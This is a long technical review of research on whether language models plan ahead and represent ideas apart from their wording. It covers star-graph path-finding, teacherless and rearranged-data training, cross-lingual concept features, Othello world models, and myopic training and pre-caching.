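In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long an arm models can learn to follow when all the training graphs have arms of the same length and the only target is the first node. They counted a model as successful at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms. A transformer with 1.6 million weights and no previous training learned arms of three nodes beyond the start, but not four. This agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding, since their shortest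 arms had four. With further training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off.

These figures are limits on what models discover from such training, and models can search further once they have learned the method. Large models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes stayed at chance, but some that had trained on shorter arms could handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues contrast these results with those of Saparov and colleagues, who got small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead by training them on a mixture of short and long searches. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward search, they handled arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

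Researchers disagree on how short an arm can be and still require planning. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses arms with two nodes beyond the start and describes the choice at the fork as genuine planning. Xu and colleagues exclude such graphs because the answer is the node next to the goal.

Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict hidden states as well as tokens solved every star graph tested, while three methods that also predict tokens further ahead did not solve them all.

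### Tasks with many right answers

Unlike a star graph, which has one correct path, a request for a joke or a maths problem has many good answers. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built four small tasks of this kind in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. Their example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer needs the punchline to pair shoes with spies, even though it comes last.

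Sibling Discovery, the task closest to the joke, uses a graph with five parent nodes that have 500 children each. The model trains on triples that list two children followed by their shared parent, and then has to write new triples. It is never given the graph and must learn it from the examples. In Triangle Discovery, it has to find three nodes that are all connected to one another in a 999-node graph, again from memory. In the other two tasks, Circle Construction and Line Construction, it has to write a scrambled list of edges that would form a circle or a line.

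The score rewards outputs that are valid, original and different from one another:

score = (number of distinct valid outputs not in the training data) / (total number of outputs)

In one of the paper's examples, a model writes eight triples. Three are invalid, two copy the training data and one repeats another output, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25.

The argument about Sibling Discovery is similar to the one about star graphs. A model that picked the parent first would need to learn which children belong to which parent, about 5 × 500 = 2,500 facts. Under teacher forcing, the model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look the parent up and isn't trained to choose one in advance. It then has to learn which second child can follow each first child. Learning these pairs separately would mean learning about 5 × 500² = 1.25 million of them, and the training set has only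 50,000 triples. Nagarajan and colleagues claim only that next-token training needs more data here, and they expect the gap to close as the data grow.

Combining teacherless and next-token training raised the score of Gemma, a model with two billion weights, nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks, mainly because the model copied its training data less. In smaller models of about 90 million weights, teacherless training helped little or not at all. A diffusion model of that size, which fills in all the tokens together over many rounds, scored up to five times as high as the next-token transformer.

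The researchers also tested their explanation by putting the parent first in each triple. As they had predicted, models trained on next-token prediction did better, but they still scored below models given teacherless training on the original order. The late position of the parent is therefore only part of the cause.

The paper's other experiment moves the randomness from the output to the input. Nagarajan and colleagues put a string of random letters, called a seed, before each training example and a new string before each test output. The models then wrote varied outputs even when the program always took the most probable token. Their scores matched, and sometimes beat, those from ordinary random sampling. Without seeds, Gemma's score was almost zero.

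The researchers speculate that when randomness enters only at the output, the model has to keep many possible answers open and average over them at each token, as with the reply to the dinner invitation. A seed, they suggest, may help the model plan by letting it settle on one answer before it starts. They say they do not understand why meaningless strings help at all.

### Copying the future into the training text

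Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, change the training data but not the network. Their method, Trelawney, copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and encloses it between two special markers. For example, the path 7 8 1 14 6 might become 7 [1 14] 8 1 14 6, where the brackets represent the markers. The copied piece never includes the first node after the fork. Half of the training examples are unchanged, and the loss is the usual one except that it excludes the opening marker.

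They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about one billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for the version that copies a randomly chosen piece of the path:

| Arms, path length | Ordinary training | Rearranged data, path only | Rearranged data, model writes a future piece first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5, 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 20, 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
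| 2, 10 | 50 | 50 | 91 |

On the shorter paths, the model chose the right arm even when it wrote the path directly, so the rearranged examples had changed what it computed at the fork. This fits Frydenlund's account. If the copied piece begins with 14, the model has to predict 14 before it has seen 8 or 1, which requires tracing only one step back from the goal. The rearranged data therefore contain easier versions of the problem.

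Model size mattered too. After ordinary training, a Llama model with three billion weights solved the graphs with two and five arms and a path length of five. With rearranged data, it also solved the longest graph without writing a future piece first. Xu and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5-7B could not learn arms of the same length as in the shorter graphs. The two experiments used different base models, and only Thankaraj and colleagues trained on the whole path, so it is unclear which difference was responsible for the conflicting results.

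The method also helped on a longer task, writing out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27 to 48 percent, and to 51 percent when the model wrote a future step first.

### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem arises when models learn from stories. In their example, Bob turns on his friend Alex, and it later emerges that Bob was a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer had to plan this secret before writing the betrayal. During training, a model already has the betrayal and Bob's confession in its context when it predicts how the plot resolves, so it can predict the resolution by simple inference and might never learn to set up a twist. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund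 doubts that it extends to tasks where the model does not have to rebuild a graph from shuffled edges.

The problem is probably milder in ordinary text. In a star graph, the first node after the fork reveals the whole plan, so a model can predict each remaining token perfectly with one lookup. A mystery story reveals its plan gradually. With three suspects, muddy footprints might raise the probability that the gardener did it from 1/3 to 0.6, and a missing key might raise it to 0.9. No simple lookup predicts the words between these clues, so a model can still lower its loss by estimating who did it, and each clue makes the estimate easier. Ordinary text also contains plans of many lengths, from choosing "an" before "apple" to preparing the end of a novel, like the mix of short and long searches that helped on graphs.

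In another respect, ordinary text provides less training signal than star-graph problems, whose inputs fully determine their answers. The opening of a novel rarely determines its ending. If the earlier text contains no evidence of the author's plan, even a perfect predictor can only spread its probability over the possible continuations.

Experiments on less artificial tasks show smaller effects. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested models on adding three-digit numbers, where the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from the later ones, and found that teacherless training needed fewer steps than ordinary training. Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. On one of two datasets, teacherless training made summaries slightly more varied at the same quality for the larger models, but not for the smaller ones.

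Thankaraj and colleagues tested their method on short children's stories, with GPT-4 as the judge. When they gave their model a sentence that the story should reach, GPT-4 chose its stories over those of an ordinary model prompted with examples 77 percent of the time. When both models simply continued a story, GPT-4 chose the rearranged-data model's version only 40 percent of the time. Its explanations mostly concerned the endings, where better planning should have helped most.

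## Whether hidden states represent ideas apart from their wording

In the bridge example, eight different wordings all stated that the bridge was unsafe. If a model represents that idea as well as the words, its hidden states should have something in common across all eight. This suggests a testable definition. A hidden state, or a feature within it, represents an idea if:

- it stays nearly the same when only the wording changes, as in a paraphrase or a translation
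- it differs when the meaning differs, even if the wording is similar
- changing it changes the model's output in the way the new meaning would.

A state has to meet all three conditions, because a vector that never changed would meet the first, and a pattern the model doesn't use could meet the first two.

Ideas also differ in complexity. A concept, such as smallness, can be expressed in one word. A state of affairs is a set of facts that are true at the same time, such as the positions of all the pieces on a board. A claim relates concepts in a particular way, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are different claims that use the same concepts. The evidence that hidden states represent ideas apart from their wording is good for concepts and for states of affairs in one board game, but thin for claims.

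### Concepts across languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and selected a word in that language. The groups of features shared across languages contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified circuits.

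The researchers then changed each part of the computation separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the smallness features with English features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The synonym swap required activations well above normal. The answer changed when the synonym features reached about four times their normal activation, and the researchers used six times.

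To find out whether such sharing is common, they recorded which features were active on paragraphs about many topics and on translations of them. For each pair of texts, they computed

overlap = (features active on both) / (features active on either)

Overlap was the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. If each text activated 400 features and 200 of these were active in both, the overlap would be 200/600, or 0.33. This was compared with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while many more were shared across languages in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

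English is still the model's default output, according to Lindsey and colleagues, because the shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. They also warn that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in this circuit, the step from "antonym" to "large" works partly by changing where the model attends, and the method can't trace that change.

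Activation patching gives similar results in open models. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at the last token of a prompt asking Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and inserted it into a prompt asking for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. When they patched the early layers, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". Around layers 12 to 16 of 32 it answered "limone", Italian for lemon, and in later layers "libro", Italian for book. The output language was determined in earlier layers than the concept, and the patch could change the language without changing the concept.

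This result leaves open whether the model has one concept of a book or a separate one for each language. Suppose that the state for a word in language i is the sum of a shared part c and a language part ℓᵢ. Averaging over k languages then gives

(1/k) Σᵢ (c + ℓᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

which leaves the concept intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" over prompts in five input languages and patched the result in at the word "lemon". The model gave the Chinese for "book" with a higher probability than when they used a state from a single language. It could also write a definition from an averaged state, about as well as when it received the word itself. The other models they tested benefited from averaging too, but all the concepts were simple ones.

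### Naming a concept from its description

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could name things from descriptions, using models they describe as trained solely to predict text. Each prompt contained one or more example descriptions, each followed by the word for the thing described, and ended with a new description for the model to complete with the right word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". Llama 3 70B gave exactly the expected word 79.5 percent of the time with one example in the prompt, and 89.5 percent with 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends, and larger models generally did better.

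They also put an example in the prompt that paired the test description with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model shifted to the correct word, so it was not simply looking up the description in the prompt.

To study the hidden states, they measured how similar every concept was to every other, and compared this pattern between prompts. The pattern from a prompt with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern from a prompt with 120. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. On a standard set of word pairs, the similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

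These comparisons don't include an intervention, and the model's state might simply represent the word "moon", which it is about to write, and not the concept. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues avoids this problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the circuit that produces this answer includes features for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

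### The board in Othello

The standard evidence on whether language models represent states of affairs comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The model received only the names of the squares played, yet a non-linear probe could read the state of each square from its activations. Altering the activations to match a different board could also change the predicted moves to fit that board.

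Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe worked well with those labels. Adding a vector to the model's hidden state could change the recorded owner of a square, and the model then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this as a two-step process in which the model updates its record of the board, then uses the record to find legal moves.

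Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal continuations depend only on the position and whose turn it is. The board is therefore close to the predictive state that an ideal next-token predictor has to keep. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a record of the board that the model uses. Later researchers criticised the early probing, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of model with a different method and presents its results as more direct evidence for the same conclusion. Othello is still an easy case, because the moves fix the board completely, whereas a story leaves most of its world unstated. The board is also the result of past moves rather than a plan for the next few.

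### The claim a sentence makes

For whole sentences, most of the evidence comes from comparing vectors. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, collected about 2,000 short English sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules", and a paraphrase of each, such as "The rules must be followed with care". They ran these through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. To isolate a sentence's meaning, they averaged the hidden states of its translations into six languages, which gave a vector T. They then removed from the sentence's own vector X the part that lies along T:

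X − (X · T / |T|²) T

They isolated grammar in the same way, by averaging unrelated sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars". The table shows how often a probe then identified the sentence's grammatical pattern, and how often the true paraphrase was among the three most similar ones. Each figure is for the best layer.

| Part removed from the sentence vector | Grammatical pattern identified | Paraphrase in top three |
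|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its own meaning vector | 85% | 66% |
| Another sentence's meaning vector | 85% | 83% |
| Its own grammar vector | 10% | 90% |

Translations into other languages thus share a direction with an English paraphrase, and that direction has little to do with grammar. It is strongest in the middle layers. But 66 percent is still far above chance, so the averages leave out much of what paraphrases have in common. The sentences had at most ten words, and the researchers did not alter any states while the model was writing.

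Paraphrases also share concepts with the original. "The rules must be followed with care" might lie close to the original because both mention rules and care, whatever they say about them. A better test would keep the concepts and change the claim. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) did something similar while studying how closely the hidden states of 16 models agree. It compared one model's states for normal sentences with another's states for altered ones. Agreement fell substantially when the alteration changed logical scope, as from "not every bridge is safe" to "every bridge is not safe", but much less when it changed who did what to whom.

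That suggests the broad similarity between models depends only weakly on roles, which are essential to a claim. However, Wu and Khosla averaged the states over all the tokens of a sentence, which may obscure distinctions between roles that are present in the individual states.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found more direct evidence that wording matters. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden state at the final token. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, a probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 96 percent of the time. Accuracy fell as the researchers made the text more unusual, with typos, odd word order or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a failure to transfer from ordinary English cannot fully explain the drop. In a test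 on exam questions, accuracy fell even for questions that the model could answer. Judging whether a claim is true requires more than representing it, so these results are stronger evidence against a stable representation of truth than against a stable representation of the claim itself.

### Summaries at full stops

If a model represents the claim a sentence makes, the full stop is a natural place to store it, because the sentence is complete and the full stop has little meaning of its own. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns. Deleting punctuation from the input also lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a long-context test from 38.8 to 35.9 percent. But a hidden state might preserve the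 wording without representing the meaning, and accuracy may have fallen because text without punctuation is harder to read.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", then set some hidden states to zero at one layer at a time. The states at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and in none of Gemma's. Even in GPT-2, much of this was due to the question mark, which ends the prompt, so the model has to gather the information for its answer there in any case.

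Their other experiment comes closer to moving a claim. They replaced the state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the state at the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the inserted sentence about 60 percent of the time at layer 4 and about 20 percent at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was very small in Gemma. The state at a full stop can therefore carry a simple claim in some models, at least after training on puzzles made of such claims.

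In DeepSeek-V3, no single word seems to hold the whole meaning of a longer sentence. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) used sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels and checked whether sentences with similar states in English also had similar states in translation. The match was much better with many tokens combined than with the last token alone. The final punctuation had been removed, so the test didn't show whether full stops hold a sentence's meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to look for claims in hidden states. One model describes a state in words, and another rebuilds the state from the description.

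### Similar vectors and shared meaning

A high similarity score can have causes other than shared meaning. A few dominant directions can produce most of the score. The choice of sentences can too, since almost any method will separate texts about football from texts about law. In a comparison of language models with brain recordings, *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that 83 to 92 percent of the alignment score remained after the researchers destroyed the correspondence it was supposed to measure. Wu and Khosla found that agreement between models averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours, where small differences in meaning matter most.

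A control with mismatched sentences rules out some of these explanations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models, each trained on separate text in a single language. Across 36 language pairs, the similarity score averaged 0.78 for sentences paired with their translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

They then tested whether one model could use another's states. They used translated sentences to fit a rotation that maps the English model's states onto the German model's. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it cannot reorganise the states to create a match. When they patched a rotated English state into the German model during a question about a capital city, the prediction changed to the English model's answer in most cases. The success rate they highlight counts any rise in that answer's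 probability, which is a weaker test than a changed answer. Even so, the patching showed that the German model could use English states, which it had never received before, and a similarity score alone would not have shown this.

Interventions like this answer the objection for concepts, and the Othello experiments answer it for the state of a board. A comparable test for claims would average the hidden states from several wordings of "the bridge is unsafe", patch that average into a new story, and check whether the characters now avoid the bridge. It would also have to show that the characters cross the bridge when the patched average comes from wordings of "the bridge is safe", which contains nearly the same concepts.

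## What counts as planning ahead

Planning usually means working out which actions, in which order, would achieve a goal. A language model acts only by writing tokens, so its goal would be a later word or idea, and its actions would be the words leading up to it. A plan has to concern text the model has not yet written, and it has to affect that text. For example, while a model writes a story, its hidden state can represent the claim that a bridge is unsafe, but this is not a plan if it has no effect on how the story ends. Researchers roughly agree on this, but they require different evidence before they say that a model plans.

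### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning, which takes place in hidden states and not in the written output, by two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have a representation of a later token or concept t that:

1. causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning)
2. causes the model to write words before t that make t fit (backward planning).

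One of their examples begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the right article depends on the noun. A representation of "accountant" that is active at "is" meets both conditions if it leads the model to write "accountant" two tokens later and to write "an" rather than "a" before it.

Their contrasting example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This meets the first condition but probably not the second. The word "is" would follow whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin does not affect that word.

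Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but define success separately. For them, forward planning means creating a representation of some property of a later word, and backward planning means using that representation to choose the words before it. They count planning as successful only if the representation causes the later word and if the words in between make that word more likely.

They measure the second part with a regeneration test on rhyming couplets. They take a second line that a model wrote, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and delete its last word and the first line. The model then completes the rest of the second line, with no sign that it comes from a poem. If the model chooses a word ending in "-ick" more often than it does for lines from other couplets, the earlier words must have favoured that ending. A shared topic could produce some of this effect,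 since a line about houses makes "brick" more likely, so they also test lines that the model wrote while they steered it towards a different rhyme.

Maar and colleagues call planning implicit if the plan is in hidden states and explicit if the model writes it out, for instance as an outline. Implicit planning is the same as latent planning. A model can plan implicitly and explicitly at once. In studies that Maar and colleagues cite, researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer had apparently shaped the written steps, even though the steps seemed to lead to the answer.

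### Tests for a plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a procedure for testing individual features. A feature has to meet two criteria. It is a future-token encoding if its direction, converted straight into scores for the vocabulary, puts a later word of the output among the top-scoring tokens. It has precursor influence if subtracting it at an earlier position does three things:

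- changes the next token
- changes at least one token between the next token and the later word
- removes the later word from the text.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature promotes the later word but has an effect only immediately before that word appears. Their "can't say" category covers cases where the later word is already in the prompt, so the model may only be copying it, and cases where subtracting the feature turns the output into nonsense. They state several assumptions behind the procedure, including that a feature that promotes a word is related to that word.

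*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes the information a hidden state contains from its effect on the model's output. Ma and Rui call a state in a couplet a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from states at other positions. The state is a causally active planning site if replacing it with one from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme. The distinction matters because the state at a line break may pick up the rhyme through attention to the word before it, even if the model never uses it from there. In several of the models they tested, the line break met the probe criterion, but replacing its state did not make the model switch rhymes.

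The table applies each definition to the two earlier examples. It assumes that the model represents "accountant" and "Austin" before writing them, that these representations cause it to write those words, and that only the representation of "accountant" also affects the word before it.

| Definition | "an accountant" | "is Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Planning-compatible (Ma and Rui) | Yes, if the noun is easiest to read at that position | Yes, on the same condition |
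| Causally active site (Ma and Rui) | Yes | Yes |
| Latent planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes | No |
| Successful planning (Maar and colleagues) | Yes | No, forward planning only |
| Both feature criteria (Nainani and colleagues) | No, if read strictly | No |

A strict reading of Nainani and colleagues' criteria excludes "an accountant" because "an" is the next token and no other token comes between it and the planned noun. The criteria are stricter than the others in this respect, but looser in another. They require the words in between to change when the researcher subtracts the feature, but they don't require a check that the original words made the planned word more likely.

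### Hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen show the limits of probes with the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. This example is also a problem for causal tests. Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden state at "4" with one from a run that has reached 20. The model might then write 22, 24, 26 instead of 6, 8, 10. The patch would have changed the third number and both numbers leading up to it, even though the model just adds two each time.

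The counting model fails Hanna and Ameisen's definition only because the state at "4" does not represent 10 as a goal, which can be hard to establish. A feature for even numbers might promote 6, 8 and 10 together, and subtracting it could change all three, which would satisfy Nainani and colleagues' criteria even though the model had no plan. Researchers can test for this by applying the patch but forcing the model to write 6 and 8 anyway. The counting model should then continue with 10, because the patch affects the third number only through the numbers the model writes before it. If the state had held a plan for the third number, the patch should still make 26 more likely. Hanna and Ameisen make a similar comparison in their work on rhyme, where they steer a model towards a new rhyme but have it finish the line it wrote without steering.

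A model that always writes the same token is easier to rule out. A probe can predict its future output perfectly, but the output is just as predictable without the hidden state. Patching in a state from another run also doesn't change the output, since every run produces the same text.

Suppose two robots each walk a mile north every day. One has the North Pole as its destination, and the other has only a rule to walk north. Their daily movements look the same, and an observer can predict that both will reach the pole. But if they came to a lake, the first might walk east to get around it, while the second would stop at the shore. Only the first robot has a destination to change, and changing it to Madrid would also change the direction it walks.

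When a model writes a story that gets gloomier with every sentence, it may be working towards a sad ending, or it may only be making each sentence a little darker than the last. Turning down a feature for gloom would change the ending and the sentences before it in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. A better test would add a cheerful event halfway through and check whether the model steers the story back towards the sad ending. Without such tests, the case for a plan depends on evidence that the feature represents the ending rather than the mood.

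### How plans differ

Even clear cases of planning can differ. The model may plan two tokens ahead or two pages ahead. It may plan a specific word, such as "night", or only some word that rhymes with "light". Reaching the goal may take one supporting word, such as "an", or a series of steps that each depend on the one before, as in a star graph. The model may settle on a plan once and keep to it, or work it out again at every token.

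Some definitions cover more of this range than others. Nainani and colleagues look for particular tokens, so they would miss a plan for a sad ending that could use many different words. Hanna and Ameisen allow a concept as the goal, and Maar and colleagues allow a property such as a rhyme. Evidence of planning at one point in this range is also weak evidence of planning at another, since a model that can prepare for the word "accountant" may be unable to prepare for the end of a chapter.

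Plans also differ in how many options the model keeps open. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, make this part of their account of planning. They say that a good planner looks ahead and is also "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several possible futures in play before committing to one. To look for both properties, they train a network to compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, and then measure the mutual information between codes A and B from different parts of the computation:

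I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If B has two equally likely values and A, which also has two, identifies the right one 75 percent of the time, their mutual information is 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the horizon depended on the task, and that hidden states contained information about correct continuations that the model did not write. They compare these quantities within each experiment and do not treat them as a direct measure of planning. That caution is necessary because mutual information does not show that the model uses the information. In a path-finding task, for example, a hidden state could contain the unused route only because the model has read the graph.

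### Preparing information for later

A model can also prepare for later text without choosing what that text will be. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why later predictions can use information from earlier hidden states. In pre-caching, the model computes information that helps predict later tokens but not the current one, and doing so may make the current prediction worse. With breadcrumbs, the information most useful for the current prediction also happens to help later ones.

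When the name "Maria" appears in a story, the next word is probably a verb, whatever Maria's gender, but a later sentence may need "she". If the model works out the gender at "Maria" to help with that later sentence, it is pre-caching. If a text begins "The recipe calls for", recognising that the subject is cooking is a breadcrumb, because it helps to predict "flour" immediately and "oven" a paragraph later.

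Neither "pre-caching" nor "breadcrumbs" means the same as planning. Representing Maria's gender prepares the model to write a pronoun but does not commit it to writing one. A plan can also be a breadcrumb, as when representing "accountant" helps the model predict "an", the next token. Next-token training rewards this immediately. Evidence that a model does little pre-caching is therefore not evidence that it does little planning.

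Hanna and Ameisen give other reasons why planning might be hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn which earlier words suit it, and what it learns about articles does not teach it to prepare a rhyme. They suggest that models learn to plan only after they run out of simpler ways to lower the loss. Teacher forcing may further reduce the pressure to plan. If a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text may create more pressure to plan.

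### Myopic training

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues compare ordinary training with myopic training, which blocks gradients from later losses to earlier hidden states. The model can still attend to earlier states, but training doesn't optimize those states for later predictions, so any information in them that helps with later predictions must be there for another reason.

Write ℓᵢ(θ′, θ) for the expected loss at position i when the model uses weights θ′ for all earlier positions and θ for the current one. The weights θ′ are myopic if

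θ′ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ′, θ) over all choices of θ

A model is myopic if, with the earlier hidden states held fixed, no other weights would improve its current predictions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss of any myopic model minus the lowest loss of any model with the same architecture. A large gap means good prediction depends on pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that should require it. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

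yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The model only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer transformer can compute sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at position n, where the result is useless, and add up ten stored results in its second layer at a later position. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once.

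The table gives the error of each trained model, divided by p. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| How often the switch is on | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |

Probes confirmed that the ordinary model had computed the sine of the current number by the end of its first layer, even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance that a given sine is not needed at any of the next ten positions is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to do work that does not help predict the next token and will probably never be needed.

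### Pre-caching in ordinary text

The effect was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28, and myopic training reached 3.40. A version that could not use any information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context, mostly through breadcrumbs. It predicted the start of a text better than the ordinary model did, but soon fell behind.

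A small gap doesn't rule out a large amount of pre-caching. If pre-caching raised the loss on current predictions by 0.30 and lowered it on later ones by 0.35, the gap would be only 0.05. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another model that received the ordinary model's earlier hidden states and was optimized only for the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so pre-caching raised the ordinary model's loss on current predictions by only about 0.02 per token.

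Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does little pre-caching, which is fair compared with the total value of context. But 0.12 is not negligible by the field's standards. Before the recent acceleration, the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's code fell by less than a fifth of that each year, although this comparison is also loose.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The gap grew with model size from 70 million weights upwards, and they describe pre-caching in the largest models as no longer negligible. However, these models had already gone through ordinary training before the researchers trained them further in one of the two ways. The myopic versions therefore started with whatever pre-caching the models had already learned, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

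After these 2024 results, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap in very small models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, which raised perplexity from about 13 to 27. The importance of pre-caching therefore cannot depend only on model size.

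Most of this pre-caching was probably not for grammar, since probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, pre-caching did help produce a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came. A toy task shows another possible use of pre-caching, one closer to taking notes than to planning. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever token most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve the task, a model has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", which doesn't help it predict the next random token. Myopic models could not learn the task.

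Rofin and colleagues also trace some apparently useless features to what they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear at others where it has no use. This is distinct from both pre-caching and breadcrumbs in the usual sense. In a model trained on Othello, circuit sharing and pre-caching together produced a record of squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, though it was less accurate than the record of squares that did.

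They then looked at Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion weights. For each feature, they removed it at one position i and measured how far the model's predictions changed. If dⱼ is the change in the prediction of token j, their measure is

Q = (Σⱼ>ᵢ₊₁ dⱼ) / dᵢ₊₁

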